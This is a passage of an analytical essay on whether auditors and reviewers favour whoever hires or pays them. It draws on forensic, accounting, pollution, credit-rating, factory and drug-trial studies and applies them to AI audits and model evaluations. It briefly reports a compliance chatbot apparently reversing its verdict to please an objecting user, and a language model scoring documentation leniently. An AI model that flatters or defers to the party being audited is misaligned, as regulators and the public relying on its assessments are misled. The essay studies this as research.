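The size of the shift was unrelated to the experts' experience, specialty or attitude towards sex offenders. Only 4 of the 108 guessed that the job was not genuine. When the researchers later sent participants their scores and asked who was most vulnerable to this kind of bias, people tended to name somebody unlike themselves. Public employees named private practitioners, for example, and older experts named younger ones. The shift was an average, and Murrie said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that not every expert showed biased scoring.

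Two features of the design make the result harder to interpret. No group worked for a neutral body such as a court, so the experiment cannot show whether the prosecution's experts were too harsh, the defence's too lenient, or both. The lawyer also tailored his talk to the side he claimed to represent, so part of the effect may be ordinary persuasion rather than loyalty. This second problem hardly matters for predicting what happens in practice, since a vendor will usually brief its auditor too, but it does matter for remedies, because a reviewer who heard from both sides might be less affected.

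Opposing experts' scores differ more in real commitment proceedings than they did in the experiment. Palo Alto University reports average PCL-R scores of about 24 from prosecution experts and 18 from defence experts for the same offenders. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that court records cannot show what causes such a gap. Lawyers may seek out experts who already lean their way, and a real case may exert more pressure than the experiment's 15-minute talk. The comparison with the experiment is rough, because the offenders were different, but it suggests that assignment to a side could account for around half of the gap in court. If so, letting a company choose its own reviewer may do as much damage as anything that happens after the reviewer is hired.

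### Attempts to reproduce the effect and to remove it

A recent German experiment found a much smaller effect. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 people with training in credibility assessment to judge whether an allegation of child sexual abuse was based on real events. Each participant read a letter and a summary of a phone call from either the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. The defence and the alleged victim's lawyer each argued their own side, while the court's letter mentioned evidence in both directions. Everyone then read the same deliberately ambiguous file.

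Experts working for the alleged victim rated the allegation's credibility at about 27 on average on a scale from 0 to 100, those working for the court at 28 and those working for the defence at 20. These differences were not quite statistically significant (p = .060). The researchers also asked the experts which pieces of evidence they had found most compelling and coded each piece as favouring one side or the other. The evidence chosen by the defence's experts favoured the defence significantly more than the evidence chosen by the alleged victim's experts did (p = .047).

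The side may have had a small effect on both the explicit ratings and the choice of evidence. The two results are almost identical in strength, though one falls just below the conventional cut-off of .05 and the other just above. This is a simpler reading than Otzipka and Volbert's suggestion that the choice of evidence may reveal a bias that people keep out of their explicit ratings. German experts learn to treat an allegation as unproven until they have excluded every alternative, which kept ratings low in all three groups and left little room for the side to affect them.

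The experiment also tested a remedy. Half the participants used a technique from intelligence analysis. They listed the evidence in a grid, marked each item as consistent or inconsistent with three competing explanations, and favoured the explanation with the least evidence against it. The grid made no significant difference. Within the defence group, those who used it leaned slightly further towards the defence, though this could be chance. Bias can still enter when someone chooses which facts go into the grid and when they decide whether each one counts for or against an explanation. AI auditors who rely on checklists face the same problem.

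Earlier studies of credibility assessment are inconsistent. Otzipka and Volbert describe one team that produced an allegiance effect with letters from the defence or the prosecution, and another that found no effect with the same letters. In the first team's experiments, instructions to consider both sides did not reduce the effect. A letter seems close to the minimum needed to make someone feel they are on a side, and it does not always work.

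### The auditing game in which colleagues cancelled the bias

An accounting experiment challenged the theory of unconscious bias before most of this work appeared. *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game* (King, 2000) was submitted to the SEC while the commission was considering limits on auditors' consulting work. King accepted that auditors might become biased towards their clients, but argued that pressure from their teams, firms and profession could counteract this.

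Business students played the game in 44 pairs, with one student as manager and the other as auditor, although the instructions avoided those words. In each round the manager held money meant for an investor and stole about 48, 70 or 88 per cent of it. At the same time the auditor guessed which of the three amounts the manager would take. A lower guess meant a cheaper audit that was less likely to catch the theft. If the theft went undetected, the auditor might have to pay damages, which rose with the amount stolen.

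Trusting the manager was therefore a gamble. An auditor who guessed low earned an average of about 22 points if the manager stole the least, and lost about 4 if the manager stole the most. The manager earned more by betraying a trusting auditor than by rewarding one. Auditors didn't learn what their managers had been doing until after 18 or 19 rounds, much as real auditors may not hear of a mistake for years.

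King then added two influences that did not change the payoffs. In some pairs, the players had a few practice rounds to "get acquainted", in which managers could build a reputation for honesty at no cost. These managers could later send a message promising to take the smallest amount. In some sessions, the auditors wore name tags, chose a team name and worked on a quiz together. They also knew that whoever incurred the largest damages would be named in front of the others.

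| Share of choices | Auditor trusted the manager | Manager took the least | Manager took the most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither influence | 42% | 24% | 46% |
| Friendly contact with the manager | 68% | 24% | 62% |
| Auditor team | 31% | 41% | 34% |
| Both | 48% | 25% | 51% |

Friendly contact made auditors much more trusting, and managers exploited this by stealing more. When the auditors also belonged to a team, their trust fell almost to its original level. King concluded that group ties can neutralise the bias, and that this casts doubt on the claim that independence is psychologically impossible for auditors.

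The game shows that a simple change in auditors' surroundings can alter their behaviour, but it measured only how readily they believed managers' promises. The auditors had no reason to want their managers to do well, no fee that a manager could withdraw, and no ambiguous evidence to interpret in a client's favour. The game therefore did not test whether auditors would read a vague rule generously because a client wanted them to, which is a different mistake from believing a false promise.

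The team also did not make auditors more accurate in general. With a team and no friendly contact, auditors made the most suspicious guess 49 per cent of the time, while managers took the largest amount 34 per cent of the time. With both a team and friendly contact, auditors still trusted their managers almost twice as often as the managers deserved. The team seems to have made auditors generally warier, which in one setting happened to offset the extra trust.

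The wariness may have come from the threat of being named, which added a penalty for passing a bad manager but none for a false alarm. Colleagues at a real firm may apply the opposite pressure if they notice the loss of a client instead, as Andersen's overruling of its own internal reviewers on Enron suggests. King's result is more encouraging for an AI audit firm that publicises its missed faults internally than for one that only has a strong team spirit.

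### How far experts differ without a client

An allegiance effect matters more if reviewers would otherwise agree, but in AI compliance they would often disagree anyway. Marino and colleagues recruited six legal experts for AIReg-Bench, who reached only moderate agreement about fictional AI systems. None of the experts had a client, and the instructions recommended that they all take the perspective of a compliance assessor.

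The researchers had tried to make the files hard but fair. A language model first invented systems for eight high-risk uses, such as exam proctoring, credit scoring and dispatching ambulances. It then devised subtle ways for each system to breach one of five articles of the EU's AI Act, and wrote technical documentation that showed the breach without pointing it out. The researchers steered a third of the 120 excerpts towards compliance. The experts spent about 20 minutes on each excerpt, could look things up, and had to justify every score in writing. They generally found the documents plausible, giving them a median rating of 4 out of 5.

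Of the two experts who pulled the scores in opposite directions, one scored about 0.9 points low and the other about 0.6 points high on the five-point scale, a difference of roughly 1.5 points. A company that knew this could turn many doubtful scores into comfortable ones by hiring the second expert instead of the first, without influencing anyone's judgment. An advocacy group that wanted the opposite result could hire the first.

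AIReg-Bench did not vary the reviewer's role. Its files would suit an experiment that did, but that would need many more reviewers. It would take about 115 per side to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one on the Big Four auditors, assuming one average score per person. Detecting an effect of *d* = 0.85 would take only about 22 per side. Marino and colleagues had to broaden their criteria to find six reviewers in total, because so few people with expertise in the Act were willing and able to do the work.

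### Language models as reviewers

Marino and colleagues gave ten language models the same files and nearly the same instructions as the human experts, then compared each model's scores with the median of the three experts who had scored the excerpt. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest, with an agreement of 0.863 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it was within one point of the median on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts. The weakest, o3 mini, reached 0.624. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier and current ones are far more capable, so these figures probably understate how well a model can now do the job. But a model wrote the documents and planted the faults, which may be easier for another model to spot than the faults in a real company's records.

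Models also differed in leniency. On average, Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores were 0.23 points below the experts' median and o3 mini's were 0.74 points above it. o3 mini gave a higher score than the experts on 54 per cent of the excerpts and a lower one on 2 per cent, even though the researchers had written the instructions to discourage flattery. A company could raise its average score by almost a full point by choosing o3 mini over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

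Marino and colleagues normally asked for scores that were "rigorous but fair". When they asked GPT-4o to be "harsh but fair" instead, its scores fell from an average of 0.46 points above the experts' to 0.13 points above. But its ranking of the excerpts from worst to best also moved further from the experts' ranking, so the harsher wording made GPT-4o stricter without making it better at telling good documentation from bad.

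This is the closest AIReg-Bench comes to giving a reviewer a side. Unlike a human auditor's loyalty, which develops out of sight, a model's instructions are a text that someone wrote and could publish. A company that runs the model on its own documentation controls that text. Readers of the resulting report would need to see the instructions, and ideally the results under other wordings, to know how much the score depends on them. Marino and colleagues also warn that developers might tailor their documentation to whatever a model scores highly.

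Models may also defer to the person they are talking to. Tao and colleagues describe a conversation with a chatbot built to check compliance with the AI Act. The chatbot first wrongly classified a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk after the user objected. The researchers call this user-pleasing behaviour, but the objection was correct, so the chatbot could equally have been accepting a valid correction. A proper test would also have users object to correct verdicts and count how often the chatbot changed its answer. Such a test matters because the person objecting will usually be the developer, who wants the milder classification.

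### What changes with real clients and repeated audits

Except in King's game, reviewers in these experiments received a finished file. The experiments therefore could not show whether a reviewer's side affects which records they request, how long they keep looking or what the company lets them publish. A reviewer's side could affect those things more than it affects how they read the evidence.

The stakes were small, too. The reward for accuracy was only an extra $3, and a larger one might have made the E-Settle agents think harder. No participant risked losing a client worth millions or being sued for approving false accounts. Otzipka and Volbert say differences in ratings might be larger in real cases, with deeper involvement, time pressure and financial dependence. That is plausible, but legal liability tends to reduce those differences, and we can't tell from the experiments which effect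 is larger.

The Big Four auditors' clients were imaginary, and the auditors only read a sentence about who had hired them. The effect of such a slight manipulation suggests that a real relationship would have a larger one. But the auditors may also have been acting out what they thought a company's auditor would do, knowing that nobody would suffer if they were wrong. This objection largely doesn't apply to the forensic experts in Murrie and colleagues' study, who were deceived into believing that a real offender's liberty was at stake and still shifted their scores.

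Finally, most of the reviewers judged a handful of cases in a single sitting. Real auditors return every year, so a small concession can become the precedent for a larger one. They also have time to discover their mistakes, and partners and regulators may check their work. Even King's players, who had 18 or more rounds, never had to defend an earlier approval. To learn the net effect of these pressures, researchers have to change how working auditors are hired and paid, as a team did with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

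## What changes when someone else pays the auditor

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, in western India, began requiring heavily polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues later worked with the state's regulator to give about half the plants in two regions an auditor whom the plants neither chose nor paid (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Separate teams measured some of the same pollution again so the researchers could estimate how accurate the auditors' reports were.

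Duflo and colleagues call all of these auditors third parties, but under the strict definition the experiment replaced second-party reviewers with third-party ones.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

An auditor visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, took samples of its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The rules looked strict. An audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The regulator could strip a firm of its certificate for false reporting. If a plant filed no report, the regulator could close it or cut off its water and electricity.

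Even so, regulators, auditors and plant managers all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants that kept the old system reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors could not have been taking all the samples.

The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized plants, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a reformed system with four parts:

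- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers picked at random.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, which covered the cost of the work and left a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges, which never audited plants of this class themselves, made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. The auditors knew the odds but not the dates.
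- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some plants under the old system, where the auditors had no reason to expect a check.

### How the reports changed

The clearest evidence of false reporting concerns airborne particles, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit and that 73 per cent fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found only 19 per cent of plants in that range and 59 per cent above the limit.

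If the auditors' readings clustered just below the limit because plants cleaned up only as much as the law required, the colleges' readings would have clustered there too. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters harder that day. This might explain some low readings, but not why so many fell just under the limit, or why auditors recorded fewer very low readings than the colleges did. An auditor who has taken no sample and wants to avoid attention has good reason to write down a figure that only just passes.

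The next table compares the two systems near the end of the second year. All pollutant figures are rounded from the researchers' regression estimates.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| **All pollutants: readings within the limit** | | |
| Auditors' reports | 85% | 67% |
| Colleges' re-measurements | 56% | 62% |
| **Airborne particles: readings just under the limit** | | |
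| Auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' re-measurements | 19% | 14% |

The gap between reported and re-measured compliance fell from about 29 percentage points to 5, a drop of 81 per cent. The remaining errors still favoured the plants, so there is no sign that auditors became too harsh once the plants stopped paying them.

Duflo and colleagues could check whether the reform worked simply by attracting more honest firms, because some firms, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year, audited plants under both systems. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a reformed plant than at a plant that paid it directly. Comparing these firms' reports with the colleges' measurements showed a difference in the same direction, but it was based on fewer data and could have been due to chance (p = .12).

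This evidence fits dependence on fees much better than unconscious bias, because nobody invents a laboratory result unconsciously. It also qualifies the lesson of the experiment on forensic experts, whose side affected their opinions more than their scoring of recorded facts. Those experts all worked from the same file, which anyone could check. In Gujarat, the measurements themselves became unreliable because hardly anybody repeated them.

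### How the plants responded

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, including plants that had not filed audits. Average pollution in the reformed group was lower by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how much readings typically vary. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

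This result is less certain than the one on reporting. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of it, and capping the highest 1 per cent of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping because those plants had long records of violations and their other readings were also very high.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by a statistically insignificant 2.7 percentage points. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, probably because an honest report exposed them to much harsher penalties than plants slightly over the limit. When the regulator's own inspectors found a plant less than 50 per cent over a limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10 per cent of cases. For plants at more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70 per cent.

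### Why the payer's share of the effect is unknown

Plants in the reformed group no longer chose or paid their auditors, but those auditors also earned nearly twice the usual fee, faced random checks and later received bonuses for accuracy. The experiment measured the combined effect of these changes. To isolate the effect of who pays, Duflo and colleagues would have needed other groups, such as plants that still paid their auditors but whose auditors faced random checks, and plants whose auditors were paid from the central fund but faced no checks. They judged their sample too small to divide this way.

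They also suspected that some parts would not work alone. If a central fund pays but the plant still chooses the auditor, auditors still have a reason to be known as lenient. If the regulator assigns auditors but the fee is too low to cover sampling, auditors may go on inventing figures. Without checks, auditors can easily pocket a higher fee, or share it with the plant in return for a favourable report.

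There is weaker evidence about the separate parts of the reform. Auditors in the reformed group reported more pollution from the first season, before any bonuses, so the reform did not depend on bonuses alone. Their reported readings then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when bonuses began, with no similar rise in the other group. But everyone in the reformed group became eligible for bonuses at once, so some other change at the start of that year could have contributed. There are also tentative signs that the checks mattered. After the colleges re-measured a plant that an audit firm had inspected, the firm's reports on plants under the old system became more accurate, even though those plants were still paying it.

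The regulator later adopted part of the design. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network to which Duflo and the other researchers belong, describes new guidelines in 2015 that required auditors to be assigned at random. But the experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people checking the auditors might eventually collude with them.

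### Bond ratings after issuers began to pay

Credit ratings are a cleaner example of a change in who pays, though the change wasn't randomly assigned. Rating agencies grade how likely a company is to repay the bonds it issues to borrow money. Until July 1974, Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged the investors who used its ratings. It then began charging the companies whose bonds it rated. Moody's had made the same switch four years earlier, so in between, the two agencies rated the same bonds while companies paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

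*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares S&P's ratings with Moody's ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower while investors paid for them. After S&P began charging issuers instead, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. In a 2011 summary of the research, Jiang and colleagues put the average rise at about 20 per cent of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. The higher ratings lowered the interest rate on an average bond by about a tenth of a percentage point, saving the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

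A change in the economy is a poor explanation for the rise because it should have affected both agencies' ratings. The rise also occurred only among bonds likely to bring in higher fees and bonds of lower credit quality, where the conflict of interest was greatest. S&P could have revised its methods for unrelated reasons at about the same time, but that revision would have had to raise ratings for only those same bonds.

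A more serious objection is that S&P may have become better informed. An issuer that has hired an agency has more reason to show it private plans and accounts. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) tested this idea on the same period. Companies that received more optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies went on to earn higher profits. These agencies also became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, relative to agencies that charged investors. On this reading, S&P's earlier ratings were too low because it lacked information about the issuers.

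Both findings could be right. An agency that learns more about every issuer can rank them by risk more accurately and still be slightly generous to its most profitable clients. Private information might matter most for weaker companies, which would explain part of the pattern that Jiang and colleagues attribute to conflicts of interest. In DeAngelo's terms, a reviewer paid by the issuer may be more likely to discover a problem but less likely to report it, so investors could end up better or worse off.

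Research on more recent ratings is less favourable to having issuers pay. Duflo and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang, who found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the more business-oriented team that rated them. They also cite Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that charged issuers and one that charged investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the agency that charged issuers seemed to have more business at stake.

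### Factory audits and returning auditors

Brands that buy clothes, toys and electronics from foreign suppliers often send auditors to check for child labour, blocked fire exits, unpaid wages and similar violations. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 such audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The brand paid for some of these audits, and the factory or an intermediary working with it paid for others.

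Auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit. They recorded 8 per cent fewer when the factory or an intermediary paid for the audit than when the brand did, and 4 per cent fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. Short and colleagues compared each factory with itself over time, so permanent differences between factories cannot explain these results. They also adjusted for the size of the audit team, whether the visit was a surprise, and how many times the auditing company had already audited the factory.

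Other features of the audit team mattered about as much as who paid. All-female and mixed teams recorded roughly 5 to 7 per cent more violations than all-male teams. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the company's courses would record about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two, a bigger difference than the payer made. A brand that paid for its own audits but accepted poorly trained auditors could easily miss more violations because of the poor training than it found by paying.

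Nobody re-inspected these factories, so a shorter list of violations might mean that there were fewer violations. Brands might have made suppliers pay for audits once they had stopped worrying about those suppliers. Interviews by Short and colleagues indicated that brands nearly always decided who paid and did not base the decision on a factory's record. That makes this explanation less likely, but interviews about general practice cannot rule it out, and the researchers call for randomised experiments.

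The result for returning auditors is harder to interpret. A returning auditor may overlook things after becoming friendly with the managers, or may keep checking the same places. But the managers may have fixed the problems that auditor tends to notice, or the auditor may have learned that what looked suspicious last year has a good explanation. Only a second inspection by an auditor new to the factory could distinguish leniency from real improvement.

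The 8 per cent effect is far smaller than the one in Gujarat, and one reason may be that these factories had less power. The brand usually decided which factories to audit, and the same auditing company did the work whoever paid. The comparison therefore leaves out any leniency that factories could have obtained by choosing a softer firm. Human Rights Watch, the campaign group, describes arrangements in which factories both chose and paid their auditors. Auditors told it about requests to delete findings, or to leave the more serious ones out of the report and pass them on orally or in separate emails.

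### Drug trials paid for by the manufacturer

A trial funded by a drug company is closer to a developer testing its own product than to an outside audit, but researchers have studied the payer's influence on trials more than on almost any other kind of review. In 2017 Cochrane, an organisation that specialises in reviews of medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. In it, Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers that each compared company-funded studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (2021).

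Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as independently funded ones to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60 in 100 independently funded studies favoured a product, about 76 in 100 company-funded studies would report favourable results and about 80 would reach favourable conclusions. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. They had only four papers on harmful side effects, too few to tell whether funding made a difference.

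The usual signs of a badly run trial did not explain the gap. Company-funded studies were about as likely as others to assign patients properly and to follow them up, and they did better at concealing which treatment each patient was receiving. But their written conclusions agreed with their results less often. Similarly, an AI auditor could test a hiring tool properly and then write a summary that makes the results seem better than they are.

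Companies might also fund trials mainly when they already expect a drug to succeed, or might compare it with a weak alternative. Either way, the payer would influence what is tested, and every result could still be honest. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, addressed this by looking at psychiatric drugs that different sponsors had tested against the same alternatives. A drug still appeared substantially more effective when its manufacturer paid for the trial, and observable differences in trial design did not explain this.

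In one of Oostrom's examples, reported by ScienceBlog, the antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of 14 trials that Effexor's manufacturer funded alone, but in only 1 of 3 trials with other funding. With so few trials in the second group, a gap that large would appear by chance about 12 times in 100, so the example only illustrates the pattern, and the evidence for it comes from the full set of drugs.

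Oostrom found that selective publication was an important part of the explanation. A manufacturer can leave a disappointing trial unpublished, even if the scientists who ran it were unbiased. This suggests requiring companies to register trials before they start, rather than changing who pays. Outsiders could then see which results never appeared, and Oostrom thinks registration may reduce the bias in the published results.

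Results still differ by funding source in recent prominent trials. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials funded only by industry, and in 80 per cent of those that combined industry money with other sources. This is weak evidence that the funding caused the difference, because the sample contains only highly cited trials, and doctors may be more likely to cite a trial of a drug that works.

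### What carries over to AI

The vendor of a hiring tool can choose and replace its auditor, just as a plant owner in Gujarat could. Repeat business may matter even more in AI because developers keep releasing new versions that need assessment. The factory audits suggest that who pays has only a modest effect when somebody else decides which factories are audited and the same firm does the work. It would therefore be a mistake to change who pays but still let the vendor pick the auditor.

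Assigning auditors is harder in AI than in Gujarat, where 42 certified firms worked in the first year and more volunteered than the experiment needed. Few people are qualified to audit an advanced AI developer, and learning how its systems work takes time. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to get to know a client. But a longer assignment gives the auditor time to grow close to the client's staff, which may be one reason returning factory auditors recorded fewer violations. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that reputation would keep reports reliable without a regulator watching, even in a market with only a few large audit firms.

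Honest reports also led to cleaner water in Gujarat because the regulator was willing to act on them. It had disconnected the utilities of about 10 per cent of the plants in the year before the experiment. A developer has much less reason to fix anything if an accurate AI audit leads to no penalty, lost sale or public criticism.

AI audits differ most from pollution audits in how easily someone can check the auditor's work. An engineering college could return to the same chimney within a couple of weeks, use the same equipment and learn roughly what the auditor should have found. Some AI findings can be checked in a similar way. A second tester with the same version of a hiring tool and the same applicants' files could recalculate the pass rates for men and women, probably for less than it costs to sample a chimney. The vendor would have to grant access and preserve the old version, since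 an update could change the result even if the first auditor was honest.

A second expert's opinion on whether the tool's accuracy is "appropriate" would be a much weaker check, since Marino and colleagues found that experts often disagree even when they have no client. A bonus for matching that opinion would reward auditors for predicting what other experts usually think, and could punish an auditor who noticed something everyone else had missed.

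Proposals to pay AI auditors from a common pool or through insurers would copy only part of the Gujarat experiment, in which auditors' work was also checked. Duflo and colleagues expected that auditors whom nobody checked would keep the extra money. An AI auditor on a guaranteed fee would have no client to please, but also little reason to do the expensive work of looking for faults.

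## Developers' own test results compared with outsiders'

In Gujarat, engineering colleges could measure a chimney's smoke again. AI models are also retested, though less systematically. Developers usually publish test results when they release a model, and academics, companies and non-profits later publish their own. Nobody assigns these testers at random or makes them use the same methods, so their results can differ for reasons other than whom they work for.

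### How much detail each side gives

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published alongside new models and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely by outsiders. It scored how much each source reported about seven social impacts, from bias to the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

A source scored 0 on a topic if it did not mention it, 1 if it made a vague statement such as "We check for X", 2 if it gave a concrete result but explained little of the method, and 3 if it described the test well enough for readers to understand it properly or repeat it. When two people independently scored the same item, they gave the same score 85 per cent of the time.

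Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64, but the scoring exaggerates this gap. A developer that ignored privacy received a 0 for privacy, while an outsider who studied only bias received no privacy score. The developers' release reports alone averaged 0.56, and about two-thirds of their scores were zeros. Without the zeros, their average rises to about 1.7, which roughly halves the gap.

The researchers also searched for peer-reviewed outside papers, whose authors normally have to describe their methods. They did not judge whether anyone's tests were sound, so a badly designed but fully described test could still score 3. The researchers disclose that some of them had worked on models or evaluations in the sample.

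### What developers leave out

The table shows how many release reports mentioned each topic and how many outside evaluations the researchers found. An outside source that tested several models counts several times.

| Topic | Release reports that mention it | Outside evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 35% | 386 |
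| Environmental costs | 41% | 154 |
| Privacy | 17% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 46% | 164 |
| Data and moderation labour | 8% | 0 |

The figures for environmental impact and financial cost make developers look better than they should. A developer could get a point just for naming the chips it used, because readers might be able to estimate the impact and cost from that.

Developers' reporting on the environment has declined sharply. Release reports averaged 2 or more on it in mid-2022, but less than 0.3 in each of the first three quarters of 2025. Established companies also cut back, so new developers with poor reporting habits cannot fully explain the fall. Reporting on bias declined too. Meta, for example, reported on it in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for the latest one in the sample. The overall trend on bias is less steady, however, and the average recovered in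 the last quarter studied.

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people about the reasons, five of them at for-profit companies. One company employee said that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate, and that evaluations often happen only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. Another said companies avoid reporting on the environment because they don't want to look bad. By contrast, sensitive content gets attention because business customers worry that a toxic answer will damage their reputation.

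Some interviewees gave more innocent explanations, such as a lack of good tests and the time it takes to design them. These are plausible for privacy and labour, but they explain the decline in environmental reporting poorly, since companies had reported on environmental impact before. The researchers found the interviewees through their own contacts, so the interviews show some of the motives but not how common they are.

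### When several organisations test the same model

Comparing the scores themselves is harder, because two organisations rarely publish results for the same model on the same test. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. For 98.2 per cent of the 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result.

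The collection omits some published results, and the software that matched different names for the same benchmark was right only 77.4 per cent of the time in a sample. So the true share with a second report could be higher, though it is probably still small.

When several organisations reported the same metric, their scores often conflicted. In 94 of 181 such groups (51.9 per cent), the highest and lowest scores differed by more than 5 per cent of the metric's range. The share falls to 7.2 per cent across all combinations with more than one reporting party, presumably because most of those lacked two scores on the same metric.

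*Evaluation Cards* does not establish whether developers' scores are higher than outsiders'. Its measure of divergence ignores direction, so scores of 80 and 86 out of 100 count as a conflict whichever one came from the developer. The measure also does not account for chance. On a 30-question test, two answers that came out differently would exceed the threshold for a conflict.

Outsiders also disagree with one another. In one of the paper's examples, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 84.7 per cent on a mathematics benchmark according to the website LLM Stats, and 98.9 per cent according to the testing company Artificial Analysis. In another, Meta's Llama 3.2 scored 20.9 per cent on a general-knowledge benchmark in results from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and 61.8 per cent in results from the organisation Arcadia Impact. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two may not have tested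 the same version.

### How honest testers get different scores

Differences in how people run a test can produce gaps this large. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, which scored 63.7 in one report and 48.8 in another on the same widely used benchmark. The testers used different harnesses, the software that puts questions to a model and marks its answers.

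To see how settings can have this effect, suppose a developer and an outsider give the same model 100 mathematics questions. The model always solves 50 of them and solves another 20 half the time. A further 20 involve long calculations, which it gets right half the time if it can run code and never otherwise. It can't solve the last 10. If the prompt doesn't specify how to write the answer, the marking software fails to recognise one correct answer in ten.

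| Settings | Expected score |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no code, answer format not specified | 54 |
| Same, but the prompt specifies the format | 60 |
| Same, but the model can also run code | 70 |
| Same, but with four attempts, any of which can count | 87.5 |

In the last row, the model gets four independent attempts at each of the 40 questions it solves half the time. The chance that it fails all four is 1 in 16, so it should solve 37.5 of them, in addition to the 50 it always solves.

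The outsider could report 54 per cent and the developer 87.5 per cent without either of them lying. The lower score predicts the accuracy a user would get by asking a question once and accepting the answer. The higher one is more relevant to a user who lets the model run code, asks four times and can recognise a correct answer. If a standard required 80 per cent accuracy without specifying the settings, the model would pass by the developer's figure and fail by the outsider's.

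There is often no official setting to resolve the disagreement. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, notes that a benchmark's documentation and released software can be incomplete or inconsistent. Testers then have to choose how to run the test, and other choices may be equally valid.

Developers also mix results from different settings when they compare their models with rivals. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download. In 22 of them, the developer copied some or all of the comparison scores from other reports. Only 8 developers reran the rival models under a single setup, and only 8 reports included any evaluation by a third party.

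Readers need to know the test settings to compare results fairly, but developers and outsiders both tend to omit them. *Evaluation Cards* looked at 180 combinations of model and benchmark that both had reported. The basic fields needed to reproduce a result were temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, and the maximum length of an answer. Developers' records had 0.0 per cent of these fields filled in, compared with 16.6 per cent for outsiders.

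Some of that difference may come from how the results were collected. The database behind *Evaluation Cards* automatically converts logs from several popular harnesses, so an outsider who shares a log may supply the settings without extra effort. A developer's score may come from a table in a paper, and whoever copied it may have left out the settings. Even so, outsiders' records lacked more than four-fifths of the fields, so an independent test is not necessarily one that others can repeat.

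### Bias, settings or access

A gap between a developer's score and an outsider's could reflect bias, different settings or different access to the model. These explanations can overlap. For example, a developer who tries several defensible settings and publishes only the most flattering result has reported a true number but was biased in choosing it. Moore and colleagues would expect unconscious bias to enter through ambiguous choices like this.

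Developers also choose which test results to publish. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, collected 5,371 scores that developers had reported for 354 versions of models on 148 benchmarks. These scores covered only 10.3 per cent of the possible pairings of model version and benchmark. Many of the gaps exist because developers have no reason to run every test, or because a test is newer than the model. But a developer could also leave out disappointing results, as Oostrom found drug manufacturers did with trials.

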